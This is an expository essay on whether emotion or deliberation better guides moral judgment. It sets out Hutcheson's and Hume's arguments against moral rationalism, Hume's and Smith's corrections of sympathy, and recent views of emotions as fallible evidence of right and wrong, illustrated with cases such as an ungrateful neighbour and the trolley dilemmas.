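# Emotion and deliberation as guides to what is right

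## What the dispute is about

People form views about right and wrong in at least two ways. They react emotionally, as when a news report makes them angry on a stranger's behalf, and they deliberate, weighing principles and consequences. Moral philosophers have long disagreed about how much to trust each. Sentimentalists, among them the eighteenth-century Scottish philosophers David Hume and Adam Smith, give emotions a basic role in morality. Moral rationalists, of whom Immanuel Kant is the best known, hold that reason can establish the basic moral truths without relying on emotion. Many on both sides grant that ordinary moral thinking uses both emotion and reason, but they disagree about which is fundamental and which should give way when the two conflict.

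The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Sentimentalism* (2014) opens with a story from the primatologist Frans de Waal that shows how the conflict can arise. J. is a handyman in a small French seaside town. A neighbour he barely knew kept asking him how to put a skylight in a roof, and J. ended up doing the job more or less alone, from morning until late evening. The neighbour's wife cooked lunch, ate it with her husband and offered J. nothing. The work would normally have cost more than 600 euros, but J. asked for no payment. A few days later the neighbour mentioned a scuba diving course, costing about 150 euros, that the two of them might enjoy doing together. J. saw a chance for the neighbour to return the favour. He said he would love to go but didn't have the money, and the neighbour went alone.

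Most readers will feel something between irritation and indignation at this, and will also judge that the neighbour treated J. badly. The feeling and the judgment arrive together and are easy to confuse, but a person can have one without the other. Suppose Anna feels indignant and then starts to reason. J. gave his help freely and named no price, so the neighbour broke no agreement and owed him nothing. Anna concludes that her feeling is misplaced and ought to fade. Ben goes through the same steps but concludes that the principle "no agreement, no debt" must be wrong if it excuses the neighbour. Anna trusts the principle over her feeling, and Ben does the opposite. We cannot tell from the story alone which of them is mistaken.

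A rationalist may not accept that description of Ben. Perhaps he set the principle aside because of a plain insight that ingratitude is wrong, and the indignation merely accompanied it. Whether that is a real alternative depends on what an emotion is, and on what a sudden moral conviction might be if not an emotion.

### Emotion, intuition and deliberation

An emotion is a felt response directed at something, such as anger at an insult or guilt over a lie. Most emotions also present their object as having some quality. Fear of a bear presents the bear as dangerous, and anger at the neighbour presents him as having done J. wrong. An emotion is fitting when its object really has that quality, whether or not the emotion is useful. In *What Roles Do Emotions Play in Morality?*, Kauppinen (2022) imagines a dictator who will torture you unless you admire him and who has the technology to tell if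 you are faking. You then have an excellent reason to want to admire him, but the threat doesn't make him any more admirable. Incidental emotions are not about the matter being judged. Disgust at a bad smell, for example, is incidental if it affects your view of a stranger in the room.

A person has an intuition when a claim seems true to them without their having inferred it. The philosopher Michael Huemer adds that it must seem true as a result of thinking about the claim, rather than from perception or memory. Kauppinen, in *A Humean Theory of Moral Intuition*, accepts Huemer's definition and stresses that an intuition need not be a belief. For example, torture can still seem wrong to someone who believes, after reflection, that it is sometimes justified. Some thoughts that people call "intuitive" are not intuitions in this sense, such as the thought that rainy summers increase sales of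 holidays in the sun, which comes from a quick inference about how people behave.

Deliberation is conscious, step-by-step weighing of reasons, principles and consequences. It is narrower than reasoning, which May and Kumar (2018), in *Moral Reasoning and Emotion*, define as forming new beliefs on the basis of existing ones. They point out that much reasoning happens without awareness, as when someone who resolved ten days ago to avoid Mr Williams sees him in the lobby and jumps behind a wall. They warn that the choice of definitions can decide the dispute in advance. If all reasoning is conscious by definition, every fast moral reaction seems to support sentimentalism. Defining reasoning as the only way to process information favours rationalism instead, because emotion then seems too crude to be responsible for any subtle judgment.

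Psychologists often pair "intuition" with "emotion" and set both against "reason", which confuses the dispute. In his influential paper *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail*, Haidt (2001) argues that quick intuitions cause most moral judgments. He counts moral emotions among the intuitions, and describes intuition as a kind of cognition but not a kind of reasoning. This may be a sensible way to divide mental processes by speed and effort, but it doesn't establish whether the fast ones are feelings.

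Some intuitions are plainly not emotions. The claim that nothing can be blue and yellow all over strikes people as true as soon as they consider it, and no emotion is involved. The same is true of the claim that if X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, then X is better than Z. Kauppinen thinks that emotions constitute many moral intuitions, but concedes that this one is an exception because it concerns the logic of comparison and takes no stand on what is good or bad. The dispute is about intuitions with moral substance, which philosophers often test on a pair of invented cases.

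In the switch case, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. A bystander can turn it on to a side track, where it will kill one person who is stuck there. In the footbridge case, the trolley is again about to kill five, and the only way to stop it is to push a large person off a footbridge on to the tracks, which will kill that person. May and Kumar report that the vast majority of people, across various countries and cultures, accept turning the trolley, while most reject pushing, even though each act kills one person and saves five. Both cases are sacrificial dilemmas, in which harming one person would save several others. Utilitarians hold that one must always do as much good as one can, so they favour saving the five in both cases, other things being equal. Deontologists hold that doing the most good is sometimes impermissible, for instance when it involves using a person merely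 as a means, and the common verdict on the footbridge case fits this view.

For someone meeting the case for the first time, the sense that pushing would be wrong may well be a feeling. Kauppinen supposes that after reading about the case 468 times, he no longer responds with even the calmest of passions, though he may still be drawn to think that pushing is wrong. A rationalist can describe this as a moral intuition without the emotion, which would show that the emotion was never essential. Kauppinen says instead that the intuition has gone too, leaving an inclination to believe, which derives from a standing sentiment of disapproval. Both descriptions fit the experience, so defining intuitions as emotional from the start would settle the dispute in Kauppinen's favor without argument.

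Deliberation can also involve feeling. In an interview that Kauppinen quotes, the philosopher Thomas Scanlon explains how he thinks about assisted suicide. He imagines himself wounded on a battlefield, in pain and about to die, as enemy troops with a terrible reputation for how they treat prisoners approach. He pleads with the medic for a shot of morphine, and the medic refuses because God forbids it. Scanlon says he would be pretty angry, and that he gets similarly indignant at a state that forbids anyone to help him die. Most people would consider this careful moral reflection, since he constructs a case, takes up the position of the person affected and applies the result to a question of law. But when he reaches his verdict, he reports anger. Anyone who compares emotion and deliberation as separate ways of reaching a moral judgment has to decide which of them produced Scanlon's conclusion.

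### What "guide" can mean

The question whether emotion is a good guide to right and wrong has at least four meanings, because a guide may be evidence for a belief, a prompt to look closer, a motive to act, or a final authority.

The idea of emotion as evidence draws on an analogy with the senses. If you hear a piano note through the wall and it sounds like a B-flat, you have prima facie justification for believing that someone is playing a B-flat. This means your belief is justified unless something counts against it. You don't have to prove first that your ears are reliable. Something that counts against the belief is called a defeater, and there are two kinds. If the pianist's teacher, who is watching the keys, tells you the note was an A, you have a rebutting defeater, because the teacher's report indicates that your belief is false. If you learn instead that you have an ear infection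 that distorts pitch, you have an undercutting defeater. The note may still have been a B-flat, but how it sounded no longer gives you a reason to think so.

Beliefs about people can lose their support in the same way. In an example from Kauppinen, you believe that Jennifer is a bad person and, if asked why, you point to something sinister in the way she speaks. Then you discover that someone has primed you to feel disgust at the thought of her, and that such priming tends to produce beliefs like yours whatever the person is like. She may still be a bad person, but you have lost your reason for thinking so. If you had instead learned that she spent years looking after a sick neighbour, you would have had at least the beginnings of a rebutting defeater.

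An appearance can persist even when there is a defeater for it. In a well-known illusion, two squares on a shaded checkerboard are the same grey but look different, even after you have checked that they match. Similarly, people who believe that flying is safe can remain afraid of it. So if a feeling persists after reflection, that is weak evidence that the reflection went wrong. It also doesn't prove that the feeling was mistaken, so Ben, who is still indignant at the neighbour after hearing Anna's argument, is entitled to ask which defeater she thinks she has found.

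A more modest view is that emotions prompt us to look for reasons. The philosopher Michael Brady defends it in *Emotional Insight* (2013). He observes that we ask people to justify their emotions but not what they see. It makes sense to ask someone why they are afraid of a dog outside, but nobody asks why they see it. According to Brady, an emotion captures our attention and holds it on its object, which leads us to look for facts that would show whether the emotion is correct. In a review of the book, Monteleone gives the example of a man whose terror of a lion leads him to notice its claws and teeth. These are his reasons for thinking the lion dangerous, and once he has them, the fact that he is afraid adds nothing. Until then the fear can stand in for the reasons, much as a smoke alarm can before anyone has found the fire. On this view, indignation at J.'s neighbour is valuable because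 it makes us look again at the uneaten lunch and the 600 euros, which are the basis of the case against the neighbour. Monteleone doubts that emotions themselves aim at getting things right. An angry person who looks for evidence of wrongdoing is more likely to find it, and a careless driver who gets angry at being honked at is often just shifting the blame.

An emotion can move someone to act whether or not it gives them any reason to change their mind. Kauppinen describes walking past a beggar on a rainy day. He is fairly convinced by the arguments that giving money to street beggars does them no good and may leave them worse off. Yet when he sees the weather-worn face and hears the polite request, it sometimes seems to him that he ought to give this time, and he feels drawn to do so. He might give without revising his opinion. Kauppinen thinks this impression is also some evidence that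 he ought to give, though the arguments against giving may outweigh it. A stricter rationalist could say that the pity has no bearing on what he ought to do and still be glad that people feel it, since without it they might do little even when the arguments for helping are good.

A final authority is something that nothing else can overrule. A thermometer is only evidence of the temperature, because a better instrument can show that it is wrong. Whether a joke is funny seems different, because it is hard to say what could settle the matter apart from somebody's amusement. The best-known claim that feeling has this kind of authority is Hume's remark that reason "is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions." Hume still wanted people to correct their first reactions by setting aside their own interests when they consider someone's character, but he thought the correction also ends in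 a feeling.

A person can accept emotion in one of these roles and reject it in another. Brady accepts it as a prompt but denies that it is genuine evidence. Someone else might treat guilt as decent evidence that they have done wrong but deny it final authority, because they think a sound argument should override it. Much apparent disagreement about "trusting your feelings" arises because people don't say which role they mean.

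### Four sentimentalist claims

Sentimentalism also has several versions, which give emotion different roles in morality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes them by the questions they answer about J.'s neighbour.

Explanatory sentimentalists hold that emotions are the fundamental cause of moral judgments, such as the judgment that someone did wrong. Their opponents may say that we reach that judgment by reasoning, perhaps unconsciously, and then get angry because of it.

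Judgment sentimentalists hold that a moral judgment is at least partly an emotion or similar attitude, or else a belief about such responses, for example that the neighbour deserves resentment. The encyclopedia contrasts an ordinary factual belief, such as one about Pluto, with the urge to thump a computer that won't work. In the sentimentalists' view, moral judgments are closer to the urge, or at least tied to such reactions.

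Part of the dispute is about what, if anything, makes an act right or wrong. Metaphysical sentimentalists hold that wrongness is response-dependent, meaning that acts are wrong because of the responses they cause or merit in suitable observers, much as rotten food is disgusting because of how it affects us. The main alternatives are that acts are right or wrong independently of anyone's responses, and that nothing is right or wrong at all.

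Epistemic sentimentalists hold that emotions are a basic source of moral knowledge or justification. They deny that reasoning alone can supply the starting points, and they also reject intellectual intuitionism, the view that we grasp some moral truths just by understanding them. The question of which guide to trust is mostly about this sentimentalist claim, though the other three claims are also relevant.

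Kauppinen (2012), in *Sentimentalism*, notes that thoroughgoing sentimentalists endorse versions of all four claims, but that one can accept only some. Sabine Roeser, for example, holds that moral emotions give us direct access to moral facts that do not depend on us, and Christine Tappolet combines a perceptual view of emotions with realism about value. Both are epistemic sentimentalists who reject the metaphysical claim. A. J. Ayer, a twentieth-century British philosopher, held that moral utterances express attitudes and are neither true nor false. His version of judgment sentimentalism therefore leaves no moral knowledge for emotions to provide. Haidt's thesis is explanatory. He says it concerns how people make moral judgments, not how they ought to make them, and he cites work by the psychologist Jonathan Baron showing that people who follow their moral intuitions often bring about bad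 results in public policy and public health.

None of the claims entails another, but some support each other. If wrongness depends on what suitable observers would feel, we would expect feelings to be able to reveal it, at least in good conditions. Roeser cannot use this explanation and needs another account of why our emotions should match facts that do not depend on them. Accepting the explanatory claim while rejecting the epistemic one is the least comfortable combination, because moral beliefs then come from feelings that give no grounds for holding them. This leads to scepticism unless later reasoning can supply the missing grounds.

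## The argument that reason alone cannot tell right from wrong

Francis Hutcheson and David Hume thought that reason alone could never tell right from wrong. They argued against rationalists such as Samuel Clarke, who held that some actions fit the eternal relations between things, and that reason perceives this fitness much as it perceives the truths of mathematics. Hutcheson, whose work strongly influenced Hume's, replied in 1728 in the second part of *An Essay on the Nature and Conduct of the Passions and Affections*.

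### Hutcheson on ends and approval

Hutcheson defines reason as our power of finding out true propositions. On this definition, agreement with truth cannot make an action good, because there are as many truths about robbery as about respect for property. It is true both that robbery disturbs society and that respect for property encourages industry. If calling an act reasonable means something more, Hutcheson suggests, it means that there is a reason for the act. He thinks people use the word "reason" in two ways. An exciting reason is a truth that moves someone to act, as when a lover of luxury pursues wealth because it buys pleasure. A justifying reason is a truth that makes us approve, as when we admire a soldier for risking his life in a just war because this helps protect his countrymen.

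Exciting reasons, the ones that move us to act, soon run out. A lover of luxury can say why he wants wealth, but if we ask why he wants pleasure, he has no further truth to offer. We must want some things for their own sake, or we would want each thing for the sake of another without end. Affection sets these ultimate ends, and reasoning finds the means to them. Hutcheson considers the reply that we will serve the public simply because we know that the happiness of a thousand people is a greater quantity than the happiness of one. He answers that this knowledge moves nobody who doesn't already care about other people, just as knowing that a hundred stones are more than one won't make a man gather them if he has no desire for heaps.

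A rationalist can accept all this. A man who cares nothing for the hundred people may still know that he ought to help them. Tilley (2012), in *Exciting Reasons and Moral Rationalism in Hutcheson's Illustrations upon the Moral Sense*, argues that the discussion of exciting reasons was not part of Hutcheson's case against rationalism. He reads it mainly as an answer to Gilbert Burnet, a follower of Clarke who had criticised Hutcheson in the *London Journal* in 1725. If Tilley is right, Hutcheson's case against rationalism has to rest on what he says about approval.

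There Hutcheson uses a similar regress. Suppose we approve of serving the public because God intends it. Why do we approve of going along with God's intentions? Perhaps because God is our benefactor, but then why do we approve of going along with benefactors? Someone may answer instead that it is best if everyone is happy. If "best" means morally best, the answer is circular. If it means happiest, we still need to know why we approve of other people's happiness. Hutcheson thinks the questions end in a moral sense, a natural tendency to approve of kindness. Tilley compares this to tasting sweetness when we bite into a strawberry. When we believe that an act came from benevolence, we approve immediately and without choosing to. The belief causes our approval, but we don't infer the approval from it.

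The regress shows that justification has to stop somewhere, but it might stop at a self-evident truth. Hutcheson's answer depends on a theory of mind derived from John Locke, in which reason works on simple ideas but never produces them. If "fit" names a simple idea when Clarke applies it to an ultimate end, then on this theory the idea must have come from a sense. A rationalist who thinks the understanding can produce new ideas need not accept this.

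### Hume's argument from motivation

Hume turned these thoughts into two more formal arguments in *Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). One starts from the influence of morality on what people do:

1. Moral judgments by themselves move people to act.
2. Reason by itself moves nobody to act.
3. So moral judgments are not conclusions of reason.

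Hume supports the claim about moral judgments by appealing to common experience. People avoid some actions because they think them unjust, and perform others because they think them obligatory. He adds that if morality had no such influence, there would be no point in taking such trouble to teach it. This is convincing as a generalisation, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Moral Philosophy* points out that Hume seems to need moral judgments to motivate without any further passion, and that he offers no support for this. Perhaps the thought that an act is unjust deters people only because they also want to be just, in which case the judgment motivates only together with a desire, as an ordinary belief does.

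Hume defends the claim that reason is inert at more length in *Of the influencing motives of the will*, an earlier section of the *Treatise*. Arithmetic by itself moves nobody to act. A merchant adds up an account because he wants to know what sum will pay his debts. Reasoning about causes tells us what leads to what, but we take no interest in a cause if we are indifferent to its effects. Reasoning can change what we do. Hume may long for a fruit that he believes to be delicious, and the longing stops when someone convinces him that it isn't. But the longing came from the prospect of pleasure, and reason only corrected the belief that directed it. He concludes that someone who would sooner see the whole world destroyed than have a finger scratched is not going against reason. He means that the preference need not involve any mistake about what is true, not that it is acceptable.

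Many people would say they have felt reason hold back a passion, for instance when they kept their temper because losing it would have been stupid. Hume thinks they have mistaken another passion for reason. Some passions, such as kindness to children or a general desire for good, are so calm that we notice them more by their effects than by how they feel. This plausibly explains many cases, but it makes his claim hard to test. If a cool conviction moves someone to act, Hume can always say a calm passion was at work, much as Kauppinen found a standing sentiment behind his reaction to his 468th reading of the footbridge case.

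Hume has another argument that reason alone cannot move us to act, which modern sentimentalists may not want. He holds that a passion doesn't represent anything, so reason cannot contradict it. When he is angry, he says, he has no more reference to another object than when he is thirsty, sick or over five feet tall. But if anger at J.'s neighbour represents the neighbour as having done wrong, the anger may be unfitting. Anyone who wants to treat emotions as evidence about right and wrong therefore has good reason to reject this argument and rely on Hume's more ordinary observations about merchants and fruit.

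Even if both premises are true in some sense, the conclusion may not follow, because reasoning is a process and a moral judgment is a state of mind that a process might produce. Adding up a column of figures doesn't stir a shopkeeper, but the total may send her running to the bank. Hume would rightly say that the total alarms her only because she wants to stay in business. But he can't say the same about a moral judgment, because his own premise is that moral judgments motivate us without the help of a separate desire. So a process of reasoning that doesn't itself motivate us might still end in a judgment that does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anti-Rationalist Arguments* concludes that Hume needs the further assumption that non-motivating processes cannot produce motivating states, which he never defends.

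Hume could close the gap by counting the conclusions of reasoning as part of "reason". The second premise would then mean that no conclusion of reasoning ever moves anyone by itself. But rationalists think that moral conclusions do this, so Hume would be assuming what he set out to prove. The wider premise also fits badly with his view, elsewhere in the *Treatise*, that beliefs about future pleasure and pain cause motivating passions. Rachel Cohon, a Hume scholar, has proposed that he means to show only that telling virtue from vice is a different activity from comparing ideas. This reading avoids the gap, but it leaves open whether the activity produces beliefs. Hume thought that some beliefs come straight from the senses rather than from reasoning, so the argument doesn't show that moral judgments are mere outbursts of feeling.

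### Hume's argument by elimination

The other argument would matter even if reason could move us to act, because it concerns what reason can discover:

1. The understanding has only two operations, comparing ideas and inferring matters of fact.
2. Comparing ideas does not reveal virtue or vice.
3. Inferring matters of fact does not reveal them either.
4. So we cannot discover virtue or vice by the understanding alone.

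Hume thinks that comparing ideas can establish only four relations with certainty: resemblance, contrariety, degrees in quality, and proportions in quantity and number. All four can hold between things without minds as well as between people. In one of his examples, an oak drops a seed, and the sapling grows taller than the parent tree and destroys it. The sapling has the same relations to the oak as a murderous child has to a parent, yet nobody thinks the sapling wicked. Hume grants that the child chooses to kill and the sapling doesn't, but he argues that the choice is only the cause of the killing, and that a different cause doesn't change the relations.

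Hume's comparison of a child who kills a parent with a sapling that kills its parent oak overlooks a difference. The child knows who the victim is and what the victim has done for him, and no sapling is related to an oak in that way. Hume tried again with ingratitude in *Concerning Moral Sentiment*, an appendix to his later *Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751). If one person shows goodwill and another repays it with ill will, their attitudes are related as contraries. But the same relation holds when someone repays ill will with kindness, which we often praise. A rationalist can answer that this description leaves out who did what first, and that returning ill for good is a different relation from returning good for ill. But Hume can accept the fuller description and ask how comparing the two relations shows that one of them is wrong.

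He makes a parallel challenge about matters of fact:

Hume argues that if you examine a wilful murder from every side, you will find "only certain passions, motives, volitions and thoughts", and that you will not find the vice until you look within yourself and find a feeling of disapproval. The same goes for J.'s neighbour. A complete record of that day would include the skylight, the lunch for two and whatever the neighbour was thinking, but it would not list the wrongness of his conduct as a further fact.

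A rationalist can hold that the wrongness of a murder consists in the killing and the motive for it, just as a football team's victory is not an extra event that happens alongside the goals. Hume denies that these facts are the same thing as the murder's wrongness, though he doesn't deny that the motive and the victim's suffering make it wrong. The football comparison helps to explain why. Under the rules of the game, the side with more goals wins, and Hume wants to know what plays the part of the rules in the moral case. He makes the same demand in his famous remark about "is" and "ought", where he complains that moral writers pass from statements about what is the case to statements about what ought to be without explaining how the second kind could follow from the first.

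Many philosophers have taken the remark to state a law of logic, that purely factual premises never entail a moral conclusion. On another reading, it concerns only how we first come to recognise virtue and vice. A colour-blind person can use an instrument to find out that a tomato is red, but nobody could have built the instrument if no one had ever seen red. Similarly, once people have learned from experience what they disapprove of, they may be able to infer from a trait's effects that it is vicious. On this reading, reasoning can give us new moral knowledge, but only after feeling has provided a starting point.

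The premise that the understanding has just two operations has drawn the most criticism. Kantians believe in a third, practical reasoning, which concerns what to will and not only what is the case. Kant proposed asking whether everyone could act on the principle behind an action. Hume simply asserts that there is no third operation, so his argument begs the question against Kantians, though he wrote before Kant developed this view.

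The sentimentalist's best reply is to ask the rationalist to describe this other kind of reasoning. Hume says it is impossible to refute a system "which has never yet been explain'd", and he sets two conditions for explaining it. The rationalist must identify a relation that holds between minds and outside objects but never among lifeless things, and must then prove that this relation would necessarily influence the will of every rational being. Even a rationalist who rejects these severe conditions still has to show that the process deserves to be called reasoning and that it reaches definite conclusions about ends. The contemporary philosopher Simon Blackburn doubts that anyone can do so. We may call a man vicious for lying whenever he can get away with it, but Blackburn thinks that also calling him irrational adds only rhetoric.

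This demand seems fair, but it is a challenge rather than a refutation. Hume also arrives at sentiment by ruling out reason, and showing that reason alone cannot discover vice does not show that our feelings can. People's feelings about one another are notoriously partial, as Hume and Smith both thought.

### Sympathy and its correction

Hume observes that we can esteem an enemy's good qualities even though they may harm us. We can also admit that an enemy has a musical voice, though this takes some self-command. He concludes that a feeling counts as moral approval or blame only when we consider someone's character in general, "without reference to our particular interest". Self-interest cannot explain our concern for people we will never meet, so Hume attributes it to sympathy.

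Hume uses "sympathy" to mean the process by which feelings pass from one person to another, which is closer to what we now call empathy than to pity. In *Of the origin of the natural virtues and vices* he compares people to equally tightened strings, where the motion of one spreads to the rest. We infer another person's feelings only from their causes or effects. For example, we form an idea of fear when we see instruments laid out for surgery or the anxious faces of the assistants. The idea then becomes so lively that it turns into fear. On Hume's theory, an idea differs from a feeling only in liveliness, and the extra liveliness comes from our vivid awareness of ourselves, which spreads to whatever is like us or close to us.

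This is also why sympathy favours some people over others. More of that borrowed liveliness carries over to people who resemble us or live nearby, so we feel more with friends than with strangers, and more with compatriots than with foreigners. Yet we give the same approval to the same qualities "in China as in England". Hume grants that this may look like an objection to tracing approval to sympathy, since sympathy varies and approval doesn't, but he thinks it is easily answered.

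Hume answers that we correct for our position, as we do with the senses. A beautiful face gives less pleasure at twenty paces than close up, but we don't say it has become less beautiful. A hard-working servant may arouse more affection in Hume than Marcus Brutus, the Roman who helped to kill Julius Caesar, but Hume doesn't conclude that the servant has the better character. He knows he would admire Brutus more if he had been equally close to him. If we each judged only from our own position, we would constantly contradict one another, and our verdicts would change whenever our circumstances did. So we adopt what Hume calls a "common point of view" by sympathising with the person we are judging and the people who deal with them.

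Suppose Ben has a friend, Clara, who once jumped into a canal to save a drowning boy. He reads about a fisherman in another country who, a century ago, rowed out in a storm towards a sinking ferry. Ben feels far more for Clara. He has met the boy's mother, and Clara has been kind to him for years, whereas he knows the fisherman only from a paragraph in an old newspaper. If the strength of Ben's feeling determined who was braver, it would be Clara. But the fisherman's granddaughter could conclude from the strength of her own feeling that the fisherman was braver, and she and Ben would have nothing to discuss.

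So Ben first sets aside what Clara has done for him. He then imagines how each rescuer looked to the people who depended on them, the boy in the canal and the passengers watching the small boat approach. He learns that Clara was a strong swimmer in calm water, while the fisherman had just seen two other boats go down. Ben also discounts the fact that the fisherman had to turn back and saved nobody, because bad luck doesn't make a person less brave ("Virtue in rags is still virtue", as Hume puts it). From this position, Ben says that the fisherman's courage deserves more admiration.

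He may still feel more for Clara. Hume expects this, and says that where our feelings are too stubborn to change, we at least correct our language. But then it isn't obvious that Ben's verdict came from sentiment. He knows that he would admire the fisherman more if he were equally close to both, which looks like an inference, and his decision to ignore friendship, distance and luck looks like a principle. A rationalist will say that Ben is now judging by reason. Hume says that what we call reason here is really a calm passion "founded on some distant view or reflection", and that we adopt the common point of view because we couldn't otherwise talk to one another about character. That explains why people who want to agree would correct their feelings. But it is harder for Hume than for a Kantian to say whether someone who doesn't care about agreement ought to be impartial.

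Smith's version gives imagination a larger part. We imagine ourselves in another person's situation, and if we can share their motives, we approve of what they did. We judge our own conduct in the same way, by trying to see it as a fair onlooker would. In *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), Smith says that to compare our interests with another person's, we must look at both through the eyes of an impartial spectator, a third person who has no particular connection with either of us. Ben would ask whether such a person, knowing the facts about the canal and the storm, could share the fisherman's resolve to go on.

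Smith shows how much correction we need by imagining that an earthquake swallows up China. A humane man in Europe would express his sorrow, reflect on the uncertainty of life and then sleep soundly, although the prospect of losing his little finger the next day would keep him awake. Yet he would be horrified at sacrificing all those people to save the finger. Smith thinks fellow-feeling is too weak to explain this horror, and attributes it to conscience, which he is willing to call reason. He says only the eye of the impartial spectator can correct the "misrepresentations of self-love". He still holds that our first perceptions of right and wrong come from feeling.

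The two corrections can give different results. Hume's common point of view includes everyone who deals with the person being judged, including any victims. But if the victims have learned to accept how he treats them, sympathy with them may reveal little to object to. Smith's spectator could still resent the treatment on their behalf. AdamSmithWorks' *A Brief History of the Editions of TMS* distinguishes several levels of spectator in Smith's work, from ordinary onlookers to an ideal one whose approval can sustain a person when the crowd disapproves. Modern ideal observer theories develop a similar idea. But the more the spectator differs from actual people, the harder it is to check our guesses about what he would feel.

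### What reasoning does before the verdict

In *Of the General Principles of Morals*, the opening section of his later *Enquiry*, Hume suggests that reason and sentiment "concur in almost all moral determinations". The final verdict probably depends on a feeling, but "much reasoning should precede" it, including drawing distinctions and studying complicated relations. He compares moral judgment with taste in the fine arts, where someone may need much argument before they can feel the proper response, and where reflection can correct a false one.

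Some of this work concerns consequences. Since we approve of many qualities for their usefulness, we have to find out whether they are in fact useful, and this can be difficult. A judge who takes money from a poor man to give to a rich one may seem cruel, and the single decision may do harm, yet the general practice of enforcing property rights may benefit everyone. Hutcheson gives a similar example, in which a compassionate person thinks it cruel to punish a child or execute a criminal. Reasoning may persuade them that the punishment does more good than harm on the whole, and the same moral sense that objected may then approve. (Whether we can check the moral sense itself is a further question, which Hutcheson also raised.)

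We also need reason to establish what happened. If one man has killed another and we don't yet know whether the dead man attacked first, Hume says we must suspend both our verdict and our feeling until we find out. Oedipus killed Laius because he lacked a fact, that Laius was his father. Nero knew that Agrippina was his mother when he had her killed, but he lacked the feelings that should have stopped him. A geometer uses the known properties of a triangle to work out unknown ones, but Hume claims that in a moral decision we must already know all the relevant facts and relations. Reason then has nothing left to do, and we judge by feeling.

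This last claim is doubtful. Hume's own example of moral deliberation is a man who must choose between helping his brother and helping his benefactor. He may know everything about both and still have to think hard, for instance by asking what he would say about a similar case in which he had no stake. Hume also gives the rationalists a good argument from the courtroom. A prisoner first denies the act and then argues that, even if he did it, it was justified. He argues in both stages, so we need a reason to think that a different faculty settles the second. Hume can reply that the second stage only brings out further features of the act for the jury to respond to, but he needs to show that it does nothing more.

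On Hume's view, Anna and Ben have plenty to reason about in their disagreement over J.'s neighbour. They could investigate whether Anna's principle, "no agreement, no debt", is a useful rule for commerce but a harmful one among neighbours. They could also check whether Ben's indignation comes partly from some unpaid favour of his own. If they still disagreed, Hume would have to say that one of them lacked a feeling which people normally have, and that no further argument could supply it.

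## Emotions as fallible evidence of right and wrong

Most philosophers who now give emotions a role in moral knowledge reject Hume's view that a passion represents nothing. They hold that indignation at J.'s neighbour presents the neighbour as having wronged J., and that this gives us a reason to believe he did, much as a tomato's looking red gives us a reason to believe it is red.

In *Epistemic Sentimentalism and Epistemic Reason-Responsiveness*, Cowan states the thesis that emotions are a source of immediate, prima facie justification for evaluative beliefs, and that some justified evaluative beliefs rest on them. Evaluative beliefs are about what is, for example, right, good, admirable or dangerous. Suppose you feel guilty about lying to your partner. On this view, your guilt can justify your belief that you did wrong. The justification is immediate if you don't also need grounds for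 some further claim, such as that lying is generally wrong. It is only prima facie because a defeater could remove it, for instance if you found out that you feel guilty about everything when you are short of sleep. Cowan doesn't claim that emotions are the only source of justification, so the thesis leaves room for other kinds of moral knowledge.

The view that emotions are evidence of right and wrong is appealing partly because it promises to end a regress. If a moral belief always needs support from another moral belief, the demand for support never stops, as Hutcheson found when he kept asking why we approve of serving the public. Beliefs about colour escape this problem because they can rest on how things look. Intellectual intuitionists think that some moral beliefs can rest on understanding alone, but Kauppinen argues that they must then explain how understanding a claim can reveal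 a truth that isn't just about our own concepts, and why our thoughts would match moral facts that have no causal influence on us. Emotions seem a less contentious starting point, since everyone agrees people have them. Cowan adds that the idea is familiar from ordinary life, where remorse can be how someone first realises what they have done.

The fact that people have an experience doesn't show that it justifies a belief. Daydreams, for example, justify nothing. Reliabilists say that an experience justifies a belief when the process behind it usually gets things right, so someone has to show that emotions usually do. Others say that it is enough for the experience to present something as true. Kauppinen says that if you vividly seem to see a bear in the woods and have no reason to doubt your eyes, nobody could blame you for giving some credence to the idea that there is a bear. He thinks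 the same is true of moral emotions. This standard is easier to meet, but the support it provides may be weak. Christine Tappolet thinks that fear of a dog surely gives some prima facie support to the belief that the dog is fearsome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that this may not be enough, because the thesis that emotions justify beliefs requires support strong enough to warrant belief.

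### Judgments, perceptions and felt seemings

Defenders of the thesis disagree about what an emotion is. Sabine Roeser holds that a moral emotion is both a value judgment and a felt state. On her view, being indignant at the neighbour partly consists in judging that he did wrong, and this judgment can be a direct grasp of a moral fact.

Recalcitrant emotions, which persist against a person's own judgment, are the usual reason for rejecting this account. Petra has read the accident statistics and believes her flight is safe, yet she is terrified as the plane taxis to the runway. If her fear included the judgment that flying is dangerous, she would be contradicting herself. That alone doesn't refute Roeser, because people sometimes hold contradictory beliefs. Kauppinen thinks the decisive point is that Petra isn't irrational in the way she would be if she believed both that the flight is safe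 and that it isn't. Another problem is that judgments usually need support themselves, so it is unclear why a judgment should be able to support further beliefs just because it is part of an emotion.

Tappolet and Sabine Döring compare emotions to perceptions instead. On their view, Petra's fear is like seeing the two grey squares as different even after you have checked that they match. Emotions and perceptions both arise without our choosing them, are fairly independent of our beliefs, and present the world as being a certain way. On this view, emotions also acquaint us with values. Adam Pelser, another defender, says that to experience something as funny just is to be amused by it. A person who never feels awe can learn from others that a mountain range is sublime, much as a colour-blind person can learn that a tomato is red, but neither has direct access to the quality.

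Petra's case is awkward for this account as well. Many people would say that her fear is slightly unreasonable, but nobody thinks you unreasonable because the squares still look different to you. Kauppinen conjectures that this is because we expect reasoning to influence emotions, at least indirectly, whereas it has almost no influence on how the squares look. Tappolet similarly appeals to the plasticity of our emotional systems. This is plausible, since people do get over a fear of flying. But if they are right, emotions are less independent of our beliefs than sight is, and that independence was part of the comparison's appeal.

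Kauppinen prefers not to call emotions perceptions, because he thinks that perceiving a property requires the property to cause the experience, and that wrongness doesn't cause indignation. Suppose someone sees or merely imagines a police officer shooting a peaceful demonstrator, and responds with a feeling in which the shooting seems wrong. Kauppinen counts such a seeming as a moral intuition when it comes from thinking about a case. He thinks the seeming consists of the emotion itself, not of an unemotional thought with a feeling added. He borrows an example from the philosopher Uriah Kriegel, who describes grieving for his grandfather and feeling the death as a loss, rather than having bodily sensations alongside an unfelt recognition of loss.

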